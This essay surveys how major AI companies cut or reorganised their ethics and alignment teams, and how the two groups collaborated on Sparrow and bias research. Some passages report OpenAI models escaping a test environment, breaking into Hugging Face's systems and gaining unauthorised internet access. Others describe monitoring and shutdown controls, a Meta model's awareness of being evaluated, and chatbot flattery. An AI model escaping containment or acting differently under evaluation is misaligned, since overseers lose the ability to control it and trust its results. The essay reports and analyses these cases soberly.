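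More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and he left before many of the others did. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had found teams where they could continue similar projects, so closing the team didn't end all of the research.

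### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure along with his resignation after more than six years at OpenAI. The company moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributed everyone else among other teams.

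Brundage wanted more freedom to publish. He also thought that people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from someone in the industry (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He was not openly hostile to OpenAI. Altman had commented on a draft of his resignation essay, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might make him less independent or make him seem so.

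He had once worked on safety testing and current questions of AI governance, but by the end he worked only on AGI. Some of his research on near-term policy had gone to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's dealings with governments and the public. So the company separated present concerns from future ones, but it didn't give the present ones to an independent ethics team. Google made a similar choice when it put its product-ethics reviewers in the division that lobbies governments.

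OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month before Brundage left. Altman announced the team on September 25, 2024, the day Murati announced her departure, and chose Joshua Achiam to lead it. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven members to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The closure was a much smaller loss to alignment research than the end of Superalignment, because the team was small and its task was to promote the company's mission.

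### Who was arguing with whom?

The clearest accounts of these closures describe arguments between people who wanted more safety work and people who wanted to release products. None of the closures is known to have begun with a demand from ethics staff. Meyer wrote that Murati often had to settle disputes between safety researchers and the more eager commercial team. Staff reportedly had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it in May 2024, which is very little time whether a researcher is looking for bias, emotional dependence or help with weapons.

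For "Empire of AI" (2025), the journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The book describes a conflict between "Boomers", who wanted to build powerful AI quickly, and "Doomers", who feared that it would end in catastrophe. This is strong evidence of a split over speed and danger, even if people who had taken sides had reasons to slant their accounts. It is weaker evidence of a fight between alignment and ethics staff, because someone who tested ChatGPT for racial bias might not have belonged to either camp.

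Several people who left connected present-day harms with long-term risks. Brundage wrote that companies cut corners on preventing biased and false answers as well as catastrophes. Leike said OpenAI should pay more attention to societal impact, along with security, monitoring and alignment. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned the same week, asked for better decision-making and more work on inequality, rights and the environment. She said people shouldn't treat her concerns and those of her departing colleagues as disconnected.

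These are public statements by people explaining why they left, so they may leave out quarrels with colleagues, including any over bias and catastrophe. Some also had money at stake, because until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of former employees who criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and promised to fix it. Still, nothing in the statements suggests that ethics researchers pushed the long-term teams out.

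### The 2026 merger and the Preparedness dispute

By 2026 the clear division of 2023 had mostly gone. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, oversaw alignment work and dangerous-capability evaluations as well as the safety of current products. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke was leaving and that Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but the timing alone doesn't show that he left in protest, as Leike did.

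A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said that OpenAI was streamlining before going public and had given the team's subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior people in existing teams. Nobody seemed to have lost their job.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, which the newspaper didn't withdraw. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

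Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. That matters less than whether anyone examines the risks together. Suppose a model falls just short of OpenAI's danger threshold for biology but is excellent at breaking into computers. A biology group might clear it without considering that it could steal the laboratory data it lacked. By OpenAI's account, it would be Jain's job to notice this, so knowing whether she has the staff and time to do it would be more informative than an organisation chart.

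### Did work on present harms gain?

If ethics work had taken resources from Superalignment, some of the team's people or chips would probably have moved to work on bias, privacy or users' wellbeing. OpenAI instead said it was moving the team's work into its research groups. Losing alignment researchers may even have hurt current users. Goldman noted that people working on AGI safety had developed some of the best methods for stopping today's models from using racist language or writing malicious software. RLHF is one such method.

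OpenAI later did more about users' mental health. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The company said it had worked with more than 170 mental-health clinicians to improve the chatbot's answers. That is a serious effort, but most outside clinicians can only advise and don't choose a launch date, and a company can stop consulting them without closing a team.

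OpenAI also reorganized or lost some of the employees who worked on these problems. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 people who worked on flattery and political bias among other things, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training. Two months later Wired reported that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, was leaving. She then joined Anthropic, as Leike had. These changes closely resemble what happened to the long-term teams, which makes it hard to argue that one side replaced the other.

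Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", published by Tech Policy Press, describes claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

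The complaints are allegations, and they don't show how many people OpenAI assigned to each problem. A company can have a large wellbeing team and still release a dangerous product, particularly if the team can't delay the launch. But the lawsuits make it hard to believe that OpenAI made present harms a protected priority after it broke up its long-term teams.

OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, both dated October 30, sixteen days after the attorneys general sued. OpenAI may have planned them long before, but pressure from courts, parents and regulators is a more plausible reason for its growing attention to teenagers than its decision to close Superalignment more than two years earlier.

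### Tighter controls in late 2026

OpenAI's attention to catastrophic risk increased again after its models escaped a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, the day it denied disbanding Preparedness, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

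Some of those resources were computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This is different from the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the monitored models used 40% of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring them would use another 8%. The monitoring also checks what current models do, whereas Superalignment was supposed to find ways to control future ones. OpenAI also said that safety and alignment projects would be the first to move to its more secure systems, so this time they had priority over other research.

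In August OpenAI said that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. On September 20 a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff took far too long to pause the work. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

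On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The long-term aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. The same day, the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns raised by its own researchers, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. According to Reuters, Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Leike had complained in 2024 that his team had too little say, but in this case safety researchers' objections delayed a product.

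OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company's controls work together as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model off the internet and monitoring it, because the company says it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. The company then has to rely more on the model's alignment and on software that blocks dangerous requests.

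Researchers can also stop a model faster now. A central system cuts off its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include an off switch, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

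After release, investigators look for users trying to carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy the model, and for cases where the model misbehaves. A lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT all night fits none of those categories, so protecting that teenager depends on other work.

The reporting lines have changed little since July. Executives can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on safeguards, and the safety teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Jain wanted to stop a training run that the research teams badly needed, Glaese would have to choose between her safety and research responsibilities.

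## Why did Microsoft, Meta and Twitter cut ethics teams, and did alignment teams replace them?

Microsoft, Meta and Twitter all cut ethics teams between September 2022 and November 2023. They had few or no alignment researchers of their own at the time, so it is much less plausible than at Google and OpenAI that one group gained from the other's losses. This was at least possible at Google and OpenAI because both employed well-known alignment researchers when they reorganised their safety staff.

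### Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined and discussed a product's possible harms to people while they could still change the design.

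A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, writes Microsoft's AI rules. A former member of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that people would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where there were none.

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn text descriptions into pictures. In tests, a prompt naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting, produced pictures almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.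 Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes than the team wanted.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, attributed the cut to heavy pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures hadn't changed. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work moving into product teams.

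About five months later, on March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs. The company said it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles over six years, both in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Employees replied that nobody was now dedicated to connecting those principles with product design. One said the decision had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

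Montgomery's recorded remarks are unusually good evidence of a motive because he was talking to the people affected, not to the press. He talked about speed and didn't mention a competing safety team. Saving money is a weaker explanation for this cut. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If each of the seven employees cost $400,000 a year, the whole team cost $2.8 million a year, while gaining that point a week late would cost about $38 million. An executive who believed those figures would worry much more about delay than about salaries.

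The Office of Responsible AI survived. In May 2023 its head, Natasha Crampton, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Those numbers support the company's claim that it was still investing in responsible AI, but they don't show how many of the 350 could do the work of Ethics and Society, which had helped designers work out what a principle meant for a particular button or picture.

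### Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Under her leadership, the company ran a contest for outsiders to find bias in one of its algorithms. Gizmodo described it as the first contest of its kind.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later. Chowdhury posted a picture that appeared to show her locked out of her work email, with the words "Happy layoff eve!" Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members of her team saying they had lost their jobs, and CNBC later reported that only one member had kept their job. Fortune (2023) dated the cut to a few days before the mass layoffs, but Chowdhury's November 4 post suggests it was part of them.

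Musk said the cuts were unavoidable because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Chowdhury suspected that politics also mattered. She said people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific, in remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), the Harvard institute where she became a fellow. Former employees said her team had been doing important new research on political bias, a subject Musk often complained about.

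Twitter had no alignment team that could have received the ethics team's money, and it dismissed half its staff, so the loss of its ethicists doesn't need a special explanation. Musk's views may still have made the decision easier. Of the three companies' leaders, he was the best known for worrying about catastrophic risk, and less than five months after the layoffs he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI training. A critic could therefore suspect him of neglecting present harms in favor of future ones, but nothing he said at the time connects his views to the layoffs.

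Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the platform, by then called X, in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Any alignment researchers who now share an employer with X's engineers have those jobs because the company builds its own advanced models, which Twitter never did. Their work isn't a continuation of Chowdhury's team.

### Meta's two ethics teams

Meta lost two teams in 14 months. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, founded the first, Responsible Innovation, in 2018 to help product teams find and fix potential harms to society. Its roughly two dozen members included engineers and ethics experts, and the team consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists. It advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PC Gamer.

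Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. It said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most members, but it didn't guarantee everyone a job. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, linked the decision to cost-cutting. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said teams would shrink.

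The second team, Responsible AI, started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40, and shrank to about 25 by October 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarizes Business Insider's reporting. The team published more than 20 "system cards" explaining how AI chose what people saw on Facebook and Instagram, though some insiders thought this took too long.

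By then much of its work had shifted towards legal compliance. One insider said the new question was how to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, thought the change was reasonable but said not everyone at the company welcomed it. One argument for the change is that a product manager can ignore an ethicist's advice more easily than a law. But in most places the law does little to cover harms such as a recommendation system making a teenager miserable.

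In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI and the rest to AI infrastructure. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the change would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. He also said the staff would keep supporting responsible-AI work across Meta.

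Benzinga reported that the Responsible AI team had been "competing for resources", but didn't name an alignment team as a competitor. An alignment team was unlikely to have won those resources at Meta in 2023, because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might take over. Meta did use techniques such as RLHF to make its chatbots more helpful and less offensive, but as part of building them. Generative-AI products clearly gained resources, since most of the Responsible AI team went to work on them.

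### Automated risk reviews

Meta still had reviewers who checked new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews. Product teams couldn't release an update until the reviewers approved it, which gave the reviewers more power than Google ever gave its Responsible Innovation team.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but manual review is no longer the default,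 and the product team decides whether to request it.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit them, while people would still handle new and complex problems. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. Allyn and Bond pointed to the EU's stricter rules for online platforms. This suggests that regulation protected human reviewers better than Meta's own commitments did.

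Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, accepted that automation could make reviews more efficient, but warned that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises". Allyn and Bond noted that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, was more favourable, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, as long as people check it.

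A questionnaire could fail to catch a feature like the race filter. Suppose a manager proposes such a filter for a dating service and has to state on a form whether it will collect new personal data. The manager truthfully answers no, because users have already entered their race. If the other questions are similar, the system may approve the filter with a few conditions. A human reviewer could ask whether the filter should exist at all. Auditors might raise the same question after people had used the filter for months.

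In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for them. This looks more like replacement than anything that happened between ethics and alignment staff, since software took over work people did.

### Later alignment work at Microsoft and Meta

Both companies took up alignment in 2025, long after the cuts. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. He wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer to how people would contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter, and he proposed building systems for limited purposes, such as medical diagnosis. The team's main job is to build models, so its size wouldn't show how many people work on alignment. It was formed 32 months after Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, too late for the two teams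 to have competed for the same jobs.

Meta's alignment work is better documented. In July 2025 Summer Yue left Scale AI, which prepares training data, to work on alignment and safety at the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). Meta had split up its Responsible AI team 20 months earlier. Meta's *AI Research Scientist* advert also invited scientists to join a "Safety Alignment" team, which is a mixed case when judged by its duties, since these included training models to follow the company's existing safety policies.

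The size of Meta's newer effort is hard to judge. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published with a new model in April 2026, credits 119 people, 16 of them as core contributors. The total includes 42 people from teams that build safeguards and five from policy, many of whom probably had other work. The newer effort is smaller than the Responsible AI team was in October 2023 if only core contributors count, and nearly five times its size if everyone credited does.

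The new group's leader has more authority than Meta's ethicists seem to have had. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk had the main say in deciding whether Muse Spark met the company's limits for catastrophic risk. They judged that without safeguards the model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and Meta released it only after adding protections. The arrangement has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the chief AI officer also wants the lab to release competitive models.

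Meta published a second report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), in July. The two reports give some idea of how Meta now treats present harms. In the table, lower percentages are better.

| Subject | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when working as an agent in test scenarios | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Flattery | 57.9% | 49.2% |
| Revealing users' details in the wrong context | 78.3% | No separate section |
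| Self-harm, child safety, violent crime and similar content | Met Meta's standards, no figures | No separate section |

The greatest improvement, on a standard alignment test, may be smaller than it appears, because the April model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% from Meta's own. Meta found only limited evidence that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Meta deserves some credit for publishing the result and for reporting that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had never seen a model so aware of being evaluated.

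The privacy result needed a follow-up. In April, Meta noted that the test concerned uses such as agents acting for people, which its chatbot didn't yet offer. In July, it let outside developers build agents with the model, which made the risk more relevant just as the separate section disappeared.

Meta says it tested for harmful content in many languages and applied stricter rules for users under 18. It withheld the figures from these tests, saying that companies have no shared standard for them. But it published figures from its own private test of flattery, so the lack of a standard doesn't fully explain the decision.

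Neither report has a section on discrimination, though the April report tests whether the model performs equally well for people in different countries, which is close to fairness research. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) discusses only political bias. Political slant is worth avoiding, but testing for it wouldn't show whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to Black patients.

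Meta has also struggled to keep the safety specialists it hires. In June 2026 it recruited three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a company that tests and guards AI agents. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that two founders would report to an executive at the superintelligence laboratory and the third to the head of FAIR, its fundamental research group. By October 2 Meta was letting the recruits go. Spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the laboratory remained focused on "AI safety, alignment and frontier risk" (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). The recruits were security specialists, so their departure is a poor measure of Meta's commitment to alignment, but it shows that newer safety teams can be as short-lived as the old ethics teams.

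Some expertise in present harms remained after the reorganisations. Eric Michael Smith and Adina Williams, who co-wrote a 2022 Meta paper on measuring bias in language models, are among the 119 people credited in April. They can help test a model for bias. But the group's published work covers models, while Responsible Innovation also advised on ordinary product features. A race filter on a dating service, for example, needs no AI model, so it would probably go to the automated questionnaire instead.

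## When have the two groups worked together?

Joint papers are rare, but two of the best known came from DeepMind, where alignment researchers and ethicists both worked in the early 2020s. The first appeared in March 2021, a few weeks after Google fired Margaret Mitchell.

### Whose wishes should a language model follow?

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) studied how a system that only produces text could behave in ways its designers never intended. Four of its six authors worked mainly on alignment, and the other two, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, specialised in ethics. The paper argued that a system restricted to words could do real damage by deceiving and manipulating people. Few people had thought so before, and earlier alignment research had mostly imagined machines acting in the physical world, such as the office-cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems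 in AI Safety".

Gabriel's influence is easiest to see in how they defined the problem. They wanted an agent that does "what a human wants", then asked whether "a human" should mean one user, a company, a country or all of humanity. "Wants" could mean a person's instructions, preferences or long-term interests. Gabriel had argued in 2020 that engineers can't solve the technical problem first and choose among these later. The choice affects which training methods will work, for example because it is easier to record what users ask for than what is good for them.

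Kenton and colleagues called their work complementary to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru. These alignment researchers adopted the ethicists' question about whose values count, but mostly left unfairness to others. Their study left out subjects such as worse performance for speakers of some dialects, job losses, and benefits that go mainly to rich countries.

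### How Sparrow learned rules

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022, brought unfairness into the project. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, listed who did each part of the work. Weidinger, Gabriel and four colleagues chose the rules and handled related social questions. Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and John Aslanides built the model that checked whether Sparrow obeyed. Some people did both kinds of work, including Maribeth Rauh, who helped with the rules, the reinforcement learning and the bias analysis. (Glaese, now known as Mia, is the executive who took charge of OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026.)

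There were 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." The researchers based them on studies of online abuse and everyday slights against minorities, and asked a lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. They turned the rules into training signals in four steps:

1. As in ordinary RLHF, paid raters picked the best of several replies, and the researchers trained a preference model on their choices.
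2. Raters were each given one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained a rule model on these records to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule.
3. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow earned more reward for replies that scored well with both models.
4. When a user asked something, Sparrow drafted eight replies, four of them using web searches, and sent the one with the highest combined score.

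For the last step, the score was

combined score = preference score × average chance of following each rule

The preference score lies between 0 and 1. The average is a geometric mean, which for two rules is the square root of the two chances multiplied together. Suppose one reply has a preference score of 0.8, a 90% chance of following the first rule and a 40% chance of following the second. The geometric mean of the two chances is 0.6, so the reply scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Another reply with a preference score of 0.6 and a 90% chance of following each rule scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so Sparrow sends that one.

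A weakness of this formula is that adding rules makes one likely violation count for less. If the first reply had a 40% chance of following one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the other 22, its average would be about 0.95 and its score 0.76. A reply with a 99% chance of following each rule but a preference score of 0.6 would score only 0.59.

Sparrow still did fairly well when testers tried to make it break a particular rule. They succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training didn't help with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. Sparrow could find web pages that supported a stereotype, and many of the people choosing the best replies had never worked with the rules. The researchers had also collected less data on upsetting subjects to protect the raters' wellbeing, which probably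 made the chatbot worse for users.

The project provides evidence on the argument that ethicists' demands are too broad to build into a product. Raters agreed with one another more when they judged specific rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than when they judged whether a conversation was "harmful" (0.37). A model trained on specific rules was also better at spotting violations. The broad rule was still useful, because at least 19 of 566 conversations in which testers tried to elicit any kind of harm revealed problems that no specific rule covered.

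So ethicists and engineers could turn some vague demands into something a machine could learn, but not all of them. Glaese and colleagues left out social and environmental justice because those goals needed other methods.

### Biases that no single answer reveals

Sparrow's rule against stereotypes should stop it from saying that women make bad scientists. But suppose 100 users each ask for a notable scientist and Sparrow names 95 men. Each answer is acceptable by itself, and the rule model evaluates one conversation at a time, so it wouldn't penalise any of them. Glaese and colleagues called this kind of skew a distributional harm. Similarly, nobody could see the racial gap in the COMPAS risk scores' false positives by looking at one defendant.

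The researchers looked for such patterns using sets of questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. One set, BBQ, includes ambiguous questions. A typical question might describe an old man and a young man outside a phone shop and ask which is bad with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

Reinforcement learning made Sparrow's results on these questions worse in 10 of 11 categories, including age, disability and physical appearance. The average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no leaning and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow giving fewer "I don't know" answers.

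A hypothetical example shows how that could double the score. Suppose a model gets 200 ambiguous questions and answers "I don't know" to 160 of them. Of its other 40 answers, 25 follow the stereotype and 15 go against it, for a score of (25 − 15) ÷ 200 = 0.05. After training, it guesses on 80 questions, with 50 answers following the stereotype and 30 going against it, for a score of (50 − 30) ÷ 200 = 0.10. The score doubles because the model guesses twice as often, though its guesses are no more biased than before. Raters who prefer confident answers over "I don't know" could teach a model to guess more often without intending any harm.

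In February 2023 a group at Anthropic led by Deep Ganguli, who had commented on a draft of the Sparrow paper, found a partial remedy. The group gave BBQ questions to models of different sizes. Asking a large model trained with RLHF to avoid stereotypes made it much less biased, though this didn't work for small models. In a separate test about student admissions, the instruction could make a large model overcorrect and favour Black applicants.

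*Alignment Backfire* (2026) is a more recent example of good instructions producing bad results in aggregate. It covers simulated groups of AI agents talking to one another in 16 languages. In English, giving more of the agents alignment instructions reduced harmful group behaviour. In Japanese it had the opposite effect, and telling agents to act more as individuals made things worse. The reversal in Japanese occurred only with Meta's Llama model. The experiments measured how agents behaved in groups, not whether a chatbot favoured some users over others, so they are only loosely related to Sparrow's biases. In both cases, though, a developer who checked replies one at a time could miss the problem.

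DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, but some of the people who worked on it kept working together. Kenton, Weidinger and Gabriel all contributed to "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" in 2024. It probably helped that the ethicists knew which harms to look for and the alignment researchers could train a model to avoid some of them. They also shared an employer and a building, but that advantage is harder to keep now that Google has moved DeepMind's responsibility unit to another division.

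### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they worried about the dangers of very powerful AI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another founder, had both worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Anthropic also set up a Societal Impacts team under Ganguli to work on present harms.

In December 2025 The Verge reported that the team had nine members, at a company of more than 2,000 people. In March 2026 Anthropic put the team, its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, into a new Anthropic Institute run by the co-founder Jack Clark. People who study ordinary users and people who study catastrophic misuse therefore have the same boss, as they did in DeepMind's responsibility unit.

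Much of the team's research is about how people use Claude, what values its answers express, and how it affects work. The team's Clio system uses Claude to sort large numbers of conversations into topics without showing analysts the users' private details. Clio once revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they made the abuse obvious, and the company removed the accounts.

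The team took a similar approach to discrimination. For a study published in December 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a language model describe 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa. They filled in each one with every combination of three genders, five races and nine ages, which made 135 versions of each decision and 9,450 in all. Because everything else stayed the same, any consistent difference in Claude's answers had to come from the person's gender, race or age.

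Claude 2 tended to favour women and people who weren't white, and to be less favourable to people over 60. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore those characteristics, greatly reduced the differences. The researchers didn't endorse using Claude for such decisions. Their method could detect the kind of bias that Sparrow's rule model couldn't.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a paired test of political bias, which gives a model the same task from opposing political positions and compares the replies. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The test focuses on American politics, and a Claude model did the main grading. The test measures equal treatment, not accuracy, so a model could do well by defending a false claim as skilfully as a true one. Four months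 earlier, the White House had told federal agencies to buy only politically neutral models. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to care about political bias that it didn't have for, say, bias against older loan applicants.

This is real ethics research, but it is harder to find evidence that the nine-person team has much power, including over launches. Its findings have changed how Anthropic polices abuse, but the company's main policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards deals with catastrophic risk rather than discrimination.

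Anthropic's other teams also mix the two kinds of work. Mrinank Sharma led its safeguards research until he resigned in February 2026. According to Gizmodo, he had studied flattery, built defences against bioterrorism, and finished with a project on how AI assistants could "make us less human". Briefly's *AI researcher says 'world is in peril' and quits to study poetry* reports that Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that acting on one's values had often proved difficult, including at Anthropic. The letter didn't make clear which values he had found hard to act on, and Gizmodo mocked its vagueness.

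Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic's staff would challenge their leaders. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who called them "Dario-pilled", meaning too devoted to Amodei, but said some of them were interested in organising. People at a competitor aren't the best judges, but a team that depends on sympathetic founders has a problem if the founders change their minds.

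In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company's founders refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, which Anthropic challenged in court. Platformer defended the refusal, arguing that the government already had huge amounts of data about Americans and mainly lacked the ability to make sense of it quickly. Anthropic was founded over concern about catastrophic risk, but here it made a large sacrifice to prevent surveillance, a present harm that ethics researchers also feared. However, the decision came from its leaders and doesn't show that the Societal Impacts team could have forced it.

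### DeepMind and the Pentagon

Google made the opposite choice, and by March 2026 it was supplying the Pentagon's workforce of three million with Gemini agents for unclassified work, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. DeepMind staff had been uneasy about military work for years, and nearly 200 of them signed a letter against it in 2024, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024).

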